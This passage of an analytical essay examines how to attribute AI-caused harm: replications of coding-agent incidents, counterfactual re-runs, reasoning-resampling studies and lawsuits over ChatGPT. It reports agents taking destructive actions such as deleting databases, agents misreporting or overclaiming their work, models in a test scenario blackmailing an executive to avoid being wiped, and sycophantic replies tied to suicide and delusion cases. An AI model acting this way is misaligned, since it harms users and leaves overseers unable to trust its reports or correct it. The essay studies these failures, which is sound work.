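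Before testing any model, Wang and colleagues run a deliberately reckless script on both copies. The script must cause the harm in the copy with the hazard and never in the control. They also compare the copies' files, tools and prompts for unintended differences. If a replication passes both checks, the difference in harm rates between the copies is a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in that replication.

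Other checks are for whether the replication resembles the original incident. Ordinary work on the task must lead to the hazard, and every detail must come from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for anything they leave out. A replication that failed only these checks would measure the effect of a different hazard.

AI agents built 108 replications of 96 incidents in this way, and Wang and colleagues ran five current models on them. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions, so the hazards caused nearly all of the harm.

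The evidence for individual incidents is thinner, since each model normally ran each version only three times. The difference was statistically significant in 32 replications. Another 23 had some harm but too little to be sure of a difference, and 51 had none. Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications. A replication counts towards that figure if just one session was harmful, and the figure includes later attempts with older models, more time or extra details about the product.

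One replication covers the start of the Hugging Face incident. Seventy agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on separate tasks, and half could not finish because their decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent. When a line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for their key. When that line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. One line of context was therefore enough to start the messages, at least in this model. The break-in depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems that an offline test cannot reproduce.

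Differences between individual replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates. Differences between root causes (categories such as acting on the wrong target) explain 18%, and differences between models explain 2%. The kind of mistake an agent made is therefore a poor guide to how often it will recur in a particular setting.

The 2% measures how much these five models differ from one another. It leaves out any tendency they all share, so it doesn't show that training hardly matters. All five caused harm in 18 of the replications, and a tendency that training gave all of them could be part of the reason.

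### 208 harmful sessions

Comparing whole sessions shows that a hazard raises the rate of harm, but a single session may have gone wrong for another reason. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions and cut each just before the first harmful step. They then had the same model generate the next step five times with the context unchanged and five times under each of several edits. The edits included removing the task's request for the harmful step, removing pressure from the task, adding a warning about the hazard to an earlier tool output, and repeating a rule in the user's message.

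An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm, by a clear statistical margin, and a neutral note of the same length did not. The neutral note controls for the effect that adding any text might have on the model's choice.

| Result of the re-runs | Sessions |
|---|---|
| At least one edit revealed a cause | 118 |
| Harm in at least 4 of 5 repeats, and no edit halved it | 42 |
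| Harm in fewer than 3 of 5 repeats, and in none of 3 more | 14 |
| None of these | 34 |

The most common cause, in 63 sessions, was a task that called for the harmful step or put pressure on the agent to take it. In 53 sessions, a warning removed most of the harm whether it came early or late, which suggests the agent had missed the hazard. In 32, repeating the rule was enough to remove most of the harm.

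These numbers overlap because 62 sessions had more than one cause. In such a session, a developer could blame the user's request for the step, and the user could blame the lack of a warning to the agent. Both would be right, because either removing the request or adding a warning would probably have prevented the harm on its own.

The figure of 118 is probably too low. With five repeats on each side, an edit counts only if it reduces harm from five runs out of five to zero. A drop from four to one would not count, even if the effect was real.

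The 42 sessions look most like the result of a disposition in the model itself. With the context unchanged, the model repeated the harmful step at least four times out of five, and no edit clearly halved that rate, including a warning directly before the step. The sessions were also concentrated in two models, with 22 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while GPT-5.6-luna had none. An account of what training rewarded would be most useful here, because it might explain why these models take such steps so reliably.

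A warning may also have helped in some of these sessions, but its effect didn't meet the strict statistical margin. Two elements of the context may each have been enough to produce the step, in which case removing only one would change nothing. Or the researchers may never have changed the decisive element. Repeating one step five times establishes a high rate in one context, but not a tendency, which has to hold across many contexts.

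The 14 sessions look most like chance. Given exactly the same context, the same model usually did something else, so each harmful session differed from its re-runs mainly in the random draw.

Chance probably contributed to more than 14 sessions, because these re-runs begin late. Suppose an agent opens the wrong configuration file in 20% of sessions and always deletes the database after doing so. Re-runs that start just before the deletion will reproduce it every time, even though 80% of sessions would have ended safely. Re-running from the beginning would reveal this, but *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends changing the context at a single decision because later steps in a full re-run can diverge for unrelated reasons.

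Wang and colleagues took the replications that each model had failed most often and re-ran whole sessions with one element changed. Without a change, 85% to 98% of these sessions ended in harm, and adding a neutral note made almost no difference. Adding a note that named the hazard and its consequence cut that share to 1 in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models.

This supports the idea that many agents had missed the danger, though not always for lack of information. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, an earlier tool output had shown the hazard. The agent did not identify it in its own text before the harmful step in any of the 164 sessions.

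### The reasons a model writes down

Asking an agent what happened would be much easier than re-running the incident, but agents are unreliable even about what they did. In Wang and colleagues' replications, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Replit's agent also misreported its actions.

Ordinary work produces similar errors. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent's report misleadingly claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 unfaithful claims, or 69.3% of those it classified, overstated what the work had achieved. One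 agent wrote "Done" after uploading its changes to a different branch from the one the request used.

Errors in agents' reports mostly overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work and found nine that the records contradicted, all of which claimed success. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. An agent's admission that it fell short is therefore better evidence than its claim of success, though these numbers are small.

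Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and it often contains a motive. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a way to test whether a given sentence of that reasoning affects the outcome:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, generate 100 continuations, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and generate another 100 continuations, each of which begins with a new sentence.
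3. From the second group, keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups:

importance = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

The measure is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers. Bogdan and colleagues applied it to 20 solutions to difficult math problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that did calculations, because a calculation often follows from a plan the model has already chosen.

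A model can also return to an idea after someone removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They counted the attempts this took and measured importance using only the continuations without the idea.

Researchers tested four models in a fictional scenario in which an AI system at a consulting firm learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. For each model, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. Some included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like an obvious motive.

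Removing these statements took roughly one to four attempts and had almost no effect. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two possible outcomes, and a model chose blackmail 60% of the time with a sentence and 57% without it, that sentence's importance would be about 0.002. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more.

An investigator who quoted the line about survival as the reason for the blackmail would probably be wrong about that line's effect. Macar and colleagues do not conclude that self-preservation played no part, since it could affect a model's internal processing without depending on any sentence. They also studied a narrow set of scenarios.

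In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it in its reasoning. They then copied increasing amounts of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had biased many small steps, so the researchers could not identify a single sentence where the answer went wrong.

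How an investigator changes the reasoning also matters. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from another context had little effect on the decision to blackmail, while replacements that the model generated in the same context had much larger effects. If a handwritten edit doesn't change the decision, that is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses is irrelevant. Having the model generate replacements is the better method, but it takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, one solution of average length in the mathematics study requires more than 14,000.

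Changing the prompt can greatly change a model's behavior and still leave its motive unclear. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, describes a blackmail experiment with Claude Opus 4.1. Removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. Given these rates, the probability that the instruction was necessary for a given act of blackmail is between 0.79 and 0.95. But the model may have taken the instruction as a reason to protect itself or as a hint about what the exercise called for, and both readings fit the rates.

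### From one output back to the training data

Re-running an incident takes the trained model as given. Influence functions are a way to ask which training examples made a particular output more likely. In principle, someone could remove one example, train the model again and see how the probability of the output changed. Doing this for every example is impossible with a large model, so influence functions estimate the result:

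influence of example z on output y = g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) and g(y) are the gradients of the model's loss on the training example and on the output. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text, and the gradient describes how that loss responds to a small change in each weight. If the two gradients point the same way, an adjustment that made the example more likely also made the output more likely. The matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. A high score means removing the example should make the output less likely.

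The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. H is also far too large to invert exactly, so researchers use approximations.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions in *Under the Influence* by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They selected cases that only the model trained on those sentences got right, and checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences as highly influential. On average they did, but results varied between individual outputs. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact in one set of training data, and at most 26% in another.

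When a model trained on Wikipedia completed a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", about two-thirds of the most influential training sentences mentioned only Paris or only France. These sentences may have helped the model, but a person looking for the source of a harmful answer could easily dismiss them. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the models' accuracy by less than four percentage points, which suggests that many facts did not depend on an identifiable set of sentences.

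Influence functions have worked better for changing how often models misbehave. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used them to choose training examples that raised or lowered the rate of misbehavior, but it could not establish why those examples mattered. The most influential examples also differed from model to model.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. A developer explaining an incident might have an incentive to do this, so agreement between several methods would be more convincing. Retraining is a stronger check, but it takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours for retraining.

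Training is partly random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same data can produce different models, depending on the initial weights and the order of the examples, so it estimates how the data affect the whole range of models that training might produce. An incident, however, involves one model that already exists. According to *MAGIC* (2025), standard methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how that particular model would have behaved with different data. Its own method holds the randomness of training fixed, much as Gumbel-max holds the noise in sampling fixed.

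Even a perfect influence score would explain only the output's probability. Like the reward formula, it doesn't explain why the sampler drew that reply rather than another.

### When the original context is missing

All of these methods work best with the original model and the complete context, and the public rarely has either. For most of the 12 incidents that Wang and colleagues never reproduced, the reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. If an agent used live websites or other outside services, even the company that ran it may be unable to restore them to their state at the time.

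Re-running an incident with a current model in place of the original can show that the mistake could still happen today. If the current model doesn't repeat the mistake, the report may still be right about why the original model made it. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of the incidents that the five current models had not, with the replications unchanged.

Reconstructing the context is probably the greater difficulty. To check their work, Wang and colleagues had another AI model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. In sessions where the hazard was present, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the first ones. These overall rates are close, but the two sets agreed on whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents. Wang and colleagues suggest filling the gaps in a report in many plausible ways and running every version,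 which would give a range of rates for each incident.

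## From the output to the injury

Software sometimes acts on a model's output directly. The command Replit's agent issued deleted the database's records without anyone having to believe the agent first. But a chatbot's reply usually harms someone only through what a person does after reading it. The man who asked about mania still had to decide whether to take the olanzapine, and he might have refused it whatever ChatGPT wrote.

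### Flattery and refusal

Suppose that prompt A comes from patients who are deciding whether to take a prescribed drug. As before, training raises the rate of flattery from 4% to 12%. Suppose also that 30% of patients refuse the drug after a flattering reply and 20% refuse it after a plain one. The share of all patients who refuse is then

old model: 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 20% = 20.4%
new model: 0.12 × 30% + 0.88 × 20% = 21.2%

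Flattery has tripled, but refusals have risen by only about 4%, because most patients who refuse have read a plain reply. A hospital that counted refusals would probably not notice the change.

The training matters more for a patient who received a flattering reply and then refused. At least two-thirds of the flattering replies would not have happened without the training change, and at least one-third of the refusals after flattery would not have happened without the flattery. If both shares are at their minimum and the two are unrelated, the training change was necessary for 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%, of these refusals. Similarly, if an explanation has two independent steps, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 49%. An explanation can therefore be more likely false than true even when each step is probably true.

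Investigators rarely have figures like the 30% and 20%. They can't get such figures just by comparing people who received flattery with people who did not, because someone already determined to refuse may write messages that prompt flattery.

### Earlier illness, other people and access to help

Other causes also affect what a person does with a reply, and both sides in a lawsuit have reason to argue about them. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions. In trials over social media, companies and teenagers have disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

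An earlier illness can make a chatbot a more or less likely cause of psychosis. The numbers in this invented example are yearly hospital admissions for psychosis per 100,000 people, with the share above the old rate in brackets.

| Group | Without the chatbot | If it adds 20 admissions to each group | If it affects only people with an earlier illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier illness | 1,000 | 1,020 (2%) | 2,500 (60%) |
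| No earlier illness | 20 | 40 (50%) | 20 (none) |

If the chatbot adds the same number of admissions among people with and without a history of illness, a patient's history is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot caused the admission. But if it mainly affects people who are already ill, that history supports the patient's claim. Only research on many users can show which is closer to the truth. Under the legal rule known as the eggshell skull rule, a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the full injury, but the injured person still has to prove that the defendant caused it.

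ChatGPT's part in the harm also depends partly on who else the user can turn to. Allan Brooks gave up his belief in his formula after three weeks, with the help of a second chatbot. Someone with a doctor or a skeptical friend at hand might have given it up in a day, while someone with neither might have held it much longer.

### A thousand replies

In a long conversation, it may be a mistake to look for the message that did the harm. Suppose a user receives 1,000 encouraging replies, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of tipping the user into a harmful decision. The chance that at least one of them does so is

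1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Removing any one reply lowers this by less than 0.04 percentage points, although the conversation as a whole makes a large difference.

California's courts faced a similar problem with asbestos. Workers had often inhaled fibers from many companies' products, and no doctor could tell which fibers had caused a tumor. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needed to show only that the defendant's product was a substantial factor in the total dose, and therefore in the risk of cancer. A person who spent 300 hours with one chatbot could make a comparable argument about its messages.

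Long exposure also makes a tendency more informative about an individual user. At a flattery rate of 12%, 1,000 independent replies will usually include 100 to 140 flattering ones. At 4%, they will usually include about 30 to 50. Sampling still determines which replies are flattering, but it has little effect on the total, so a training-incentive explanation can account fairly well for the amount of flattery a heavy user received. Real totals vary more than this because replies in a conversation are not independent. The explanation also doesn't account for how the flattery affected the user, since people respond differently to the same amount.

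### General and specific causation

American courts distinguish two kinds of causation, much as philosophers do. General causation means that a product can cause a certain kind of injury, and specific causation means that it caused a particular person's injury. The distinction became important in lawsuits over toxic substances, where an illness may appear years after the exposure and also occurs in people who were never exposed.

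Vietnam veterans, for example, sued the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin. The companies settled with most of them in 1984 for $180 million. The following year, Judge Jack Weinstein ruled against veterans who had stayed out of the settlement, because they could not show that the herbicide had caused their own illnesses. In *Sterling v. Velsicol* (1988), people in rural Tennessee sued a company whose chemical dump had contaminated their wells. A federal appeals court accepted that one trial could decide whether the chemicals were capable of causing the kinds of harm alleged, but each resident then had to prove that the water had caused their own injuries.

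A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that causation is more likely than not. When the main evidence is a difference in rates, some courts ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk, since the attributable fraction passes 50% at that point. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required families who blamed the morning sickness drug Bendectin for limb defects to present statistical evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk. The court added that a smaller increase tends to disprove legal causation.

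If the comparison is fair, a doubled risk shows that causation is more likely than not, but a smaller increase doesn't rule that out, because the attributable fraction calculated from the rates is only a lower limit on the probability of causation.

Courts have disagreed about how strictly to apply the rule. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's Supreme Court treated a doubled risk as one piece of evidence among others. An expert could combine a smaller increase with facts about the patient, such as the absence of other risk factors. The *Daubert* court also allowed that other evidence might make up for a smaller increase. Texas's Supreme Court was stricter in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). It held that plaintiffs who rely on a doubled risk must also resemble the people in the studies and rule out other plausible causes.

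The rule would be hard to apply to a chatbot because it requires rates of injury, whereas Kirgis, Moore and their colleagues counted harmful replies in their experiments. In the prescribed drug example, a threefold rise in flattery fell far short of doubling the number of refusals.

The parties would also have to agree on a comparison. In the Bendectin cases, it was pregnancy without the drug. For ChatGPT, it could be no chatbot, the previous model, or the same model with better safeguards, and each could give a different ratio. A family that blames a design choice needs a comparison with a different design, because evidence that chatbots in general increase a risk would not show that sycophancy was responsible.

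### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family, presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, and helped him plan his death. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

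In a filing attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for seven other plaintiffs later listed what their cases and the Raines' have in common: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy". These are all general features of the product, and they reached hundreds of millions of people.

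With so many users, OpenAI might have been able to predict that some vulnerable person would come to harm, which would be a reason to take more care. But that would not make Adam's death itself predictable, or show that these features contributed to it.

OpenAI answered with evidence about Adam himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said a "full reading" of his chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that the company also blamed Adam's misuse of the platform.

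Each side accuses the other of reading the chats selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the complaint had used "selective portions" that needed more context. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when, he said, ChatGPT gave Adam a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

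The two sides also count different things. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions by Adam. Combined with OpenAI's figure, the alleged 1,275 mentions would mean that ChatGPT mentioned suicide up to 13 times for each time it directed him to seek help. The comparison is rough because a message urging him to call a crisis line might count as both.

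We can't tell from either total what caused his death, because the order of the messages matters. A hundred directions to seek help could have done little if ChatGPT undermined them later, and one reply in the final hours could have mattered more than all of them. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o referred users to help less and less often after about the fourth turn. That makes the family's account of the last hours more plausible, but only the transcript can show whether the same thing happened in this conversation.

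Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle whether ChatGPT caused his death either. They might mean that he would have died without ChatGPT, or that he was especially vulnerable to what it wrote. California law doesn't require ChatGPT to have been the only cause. Under the state's negligence test, which Ayanian cites in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm. Conduct normally fails that test if the same harm would have happened without it. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims in cases like this to depend on causation, and heavily on the facts.

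Re-running an incident can help with only part of this. If OpenAI still has the full context and the model, it could estimate how often a different design would have answered Adam differently. No experiment can show how he would have responded to those different answers. A court has to judge that from what he wrote, what his family saw and what psychiatrists know about similar patients.

### The deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

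In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) describe her estate's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*. The estate alleges that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's delusions and told him that his mother was watching him. It accepts that he was already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o, which it calls "deliberately engineered to be emotionally expressive and sycophantic".

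Adams never used ChatGPT, so any effect on her had to pass through her son's beliefs and then his actions. The chats that Soelberg posted online include no specific discussion of killing her or himself. This is only weak evidence about the rest of the conversation, because he chose what to post. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history.

Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, alleging that neither death would have happened but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause this suit because it was so similar to the one over Adams's death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, writing that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide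 tied to ChatGPT*).

The ruling is procedural and does not decide what caused either death, but it shows how narrow specific causation is. The training, the user and the months of conversation were the same for both deaths, yet a court could still find that ChatGPT contributed to only one of them. Seeborg added that OpenAI may have known about only one of these risks.

Some suits over harm to third parties depend less on what the model wrote. Families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account but failed to report her to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the alleged failure is that staff did not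 report a user, the model's training incentives explain very little of it.

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that 12 California cases be coordinated, including those of the Raines, Adams's estate and Allan Brooks. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested it argued that common issues outweighed individual differences because the cases involved the same product, and even the same version. That argument is reasonable for questions about how OpenAI designed GPT-4o and what it knew, but weaker for specific causation, which the *Velsicol* court required to be proved separately for each person.

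The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In August, another judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). His approval, like the February 3 order, organized the litigation but did not decide whether ChatGPT caused anyone's injury.

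### The states' lawsuits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The complaints cite encouragement of delusions, dangerous medical advice, and replies that assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

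The states are suing under consumer protection laws, as the Associated Press reported in *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Such laws often apply even if no consumer was injured. Arizona and Iowa, two of the eight states, forbid deception in selling a product whether or not anyone was misled or harmed. A state can therefore win by proving that OpenAI made misleading statements to the public, without proving what caused any particular death.

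The remedies differ too. A family seeks compensation for one injury, so it has to connect the product to that injury. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, a training change raised the number of people harmed from 100 to 300. A court could order the developer to reverse the change without knowing which 200 people would otherwise have been safe, but it would need to know much more to divide compensation among the 300.

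Individual users still matter to the states' case as evidence. A well-documented conversation can show that ChatGPT is capable of a certain kind of harmful reply, which would disprove a claim that it never gives one. To show that "safe" was misleading, the states will probably need rates of such replies, or many cases and some idea of how many conversations they came from. If OpenAI showed that ChatGPT had not caused one of the deaths the states cite, the states would lose an example, but the charge of deception could survive.

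A training-incentive explanation is more useful here than in the families' suits because the states allege a pattern, but it can help either side. The states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports the claim that its choices made the model more sycophantic. But it also describes the sycophancy as an unintended result of combining several changes, which counts against the claim that the company set out to manipulate people. To prove intent, the states would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and wanted, such as internal messages about the version that the tone team reportedly advised against releasing.

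## Whether a tendency explains its instances

The states can argue directly from how often ChatGPT flatters people. Someone could still object that the tendency is enough to explain a single case. On this view, ChatGPT praised the strength of the man who had asked it about mania because its training had disposed it to flatter people. We accept explanations like this elsewhere. If a vase breaks in a short fall, "it was fragile" reasonably explains why, even without an account of how each crack spread.

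Whether the objection succeeds depends on what an explanation of a chance event has to do, and philosophers have argued about that for decades.

### Why opium puts people to sleep

In an old joke, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, and that the doctor has provided a little. The doctor's answer rules out, for example, the possibility that opium is inert and the merchants who sell it secretly give each customer a real sleeping drug.

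Explaining the praise by saying "the model is disposed to flatter" also rules out some causes, such as a request the man had made in another chat, because it implies that the praise came from the model's ordinary behavior. A training-incentive explanation is more informative than the doctor's answer because it also explains where the disposition came from.

Citing a tendency may still leave open what caused a particular instance. In another of Lewis's examples, Walt and Milt share a disposition, immunity to smallpox, but Walt is immune because he has antibodies and Milt because he has dormant cells that would make them. Two models could likewise flatter in 12% of their replies to prompt A for different reasons. One might have learned that agreement earns a reward, and the other might have picked up the habit from a larger model's writing, as OLMo 3 apparently did. Similarly, the coding agents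 that caused harm all count equally toward the rate of harm, but only some had already received a tool output showing the hazard.

Lewis also describes when a general explanation applies to a single case. Nearly every struck match lights in the same way. Friction creates small hot spots, and a compound in the match releases oxygen when heated. Explaining why struck matches light therefore explains most of why a particular one did. Similarly, a tendency to flatter explains a particular reply to the extent that the reply came about in the usual way, which an investigator has to check.

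### Does an explanation have to make the event likely?

Hempel set a stricter standard in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*. He held that we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* credits him with the most influential statement of this view. A statistical law doesn't make the event certain, so Hempel required the explanation to make it highly probable. For example, we can explain John Jones's quick recovery from a streptococcus infection by the facts that he took penicillin and that almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin.

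By this standard, training cannot explain a flattering reply to prompt A, because such a reply has only a 12% chance. It might explain one to prompt B, where the chance is about 77%. Strangely, the same facts about the model would explain the candid replies to prompt A but not the flattering ones, because only the candid ones are likely.

Michael Scriven's well-known counterexample is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small minority of them. We would predict that any given patient with syphilis will not develop it. Yet when a patient does, the syphilis seems to explain it.

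Hempel was not persuaded. He pointed out that only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket does not explain why someone won.

The two cases have the same structure. The outcome could not have happened without the syphilis or the ticket, so the probability of necessity is 1 in both. They probably seem different because we compare the people involved with different groups. The philosopher Lipton notes that we can explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis by pointing out that only Smith had untreated syphilis. A ticket explains equally well why the winner won rather than a neighbor who never bought one. But we usually compare a winner with other ticket holders, and the ticket doesn't explain why the winner beat them. Syphilis also doesn't explain why Smith developed paresis when most other untreated patients did not.

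Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971) showed that a high probability is not sufficient for an explanation either. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but they clear up just as often without it. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Salmon concluded that an explanatory factor has to be relevant, meaning that it changes the probability of the event, but it need not make the event likely.

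The training change passes this test on prompt A because it raised the chance of flattery from 4% to 12%. A rate with no baseline is not enough to pass. Suppose a developer introduces honesty training and then credits it with a candid reply to some prompt because 96% of the model's replies to that prompt are candid. If 96% were also candid before the training, then the training explains the reply no better than vitamin C explains recovery from a cold that would have cleared up just as quickly without it.

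### An improbable event and its mechanism

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, went further and argued that probable and improbable outcomes of the same chance process have the same kind of explanation. He imagines a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. Under Hempel's rule, we can explain why the wheel landed on red but not why it landed on black. We can't even explain why it landed on a particular red stop, since each has only a 1% chance, although the wheel has to stop somewhere.

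Railton's alternative has three parts:

1. a theory of the process, from which we can derive the probability of the event
2. the facts of the case, which show that this probability applied
3. a note that the event did in fact happen

Railton's main example is radioactive decay. A nucleus of uranium-238 lasts 6.5 billion years on average, so its chance of decaying in any one second is about 5 in a billion billion. Quantum theory explains how a particle can escape from the nucleus and gives the probability that it will. Railton thinks that when a nucleus decays, this theory and a note that the decay happened together explain it completely. The explanation doesn't show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it, because neither is true.

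A flattering reply to prompt A could be explained in a similar way. The model's weights and the context gave flattery a 12% chance, and the sampler then happened to produce it. A training-incentive explanation contributes to the first part by explaining why the chance is 12% and not 4%. On Railton's view, then, the objection is partly right, and a tendency can be part of the explanation for even a rare reply.

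However, the tendency has to be one that the instance itself had. Railton considers the possibility that uranium-238 contains two kinds of nuclei with different chances of decaying. The average chance would still predict how many nuclei in a large sample decay, but it could not explain any single decay, because no nucleus would have that chance. The earlier mix of prompts A and B has the same problem. The trained model flatters in about 44% of its replies overall, yet no reply in the mix had a 44% chance of being flattering. A developer who cited the 44% to explain a reply to prompt A would be giving the average across both prompts instead of the chance for that reply.

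Hempel identified another gap, which Railton's account doesn't close. Sigmund Freud once found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" under a date in September. He explained the slip as expressing a wish for that day to come, since business was slow and a patient was due then. Hempel observed that Freud's theory, even if correct, implies only that the slip would express the wish in some form, not that Freud would write that date in that place. Hempel called Freud's account a partial explanation.

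A reward for flattery is a partial explanation in the same sense. It makes a flattering reply more likely, but ChatGPT gave the man a specific one, which treated his arrival for care as a point in his favor. Praise for his patience in the waiting room would also have been flattery, but would probably have had less effect on whether he thought he was ill. If the harm depended on what ChatGPT praised, explaining why it praised him at all leaves out the most important part.

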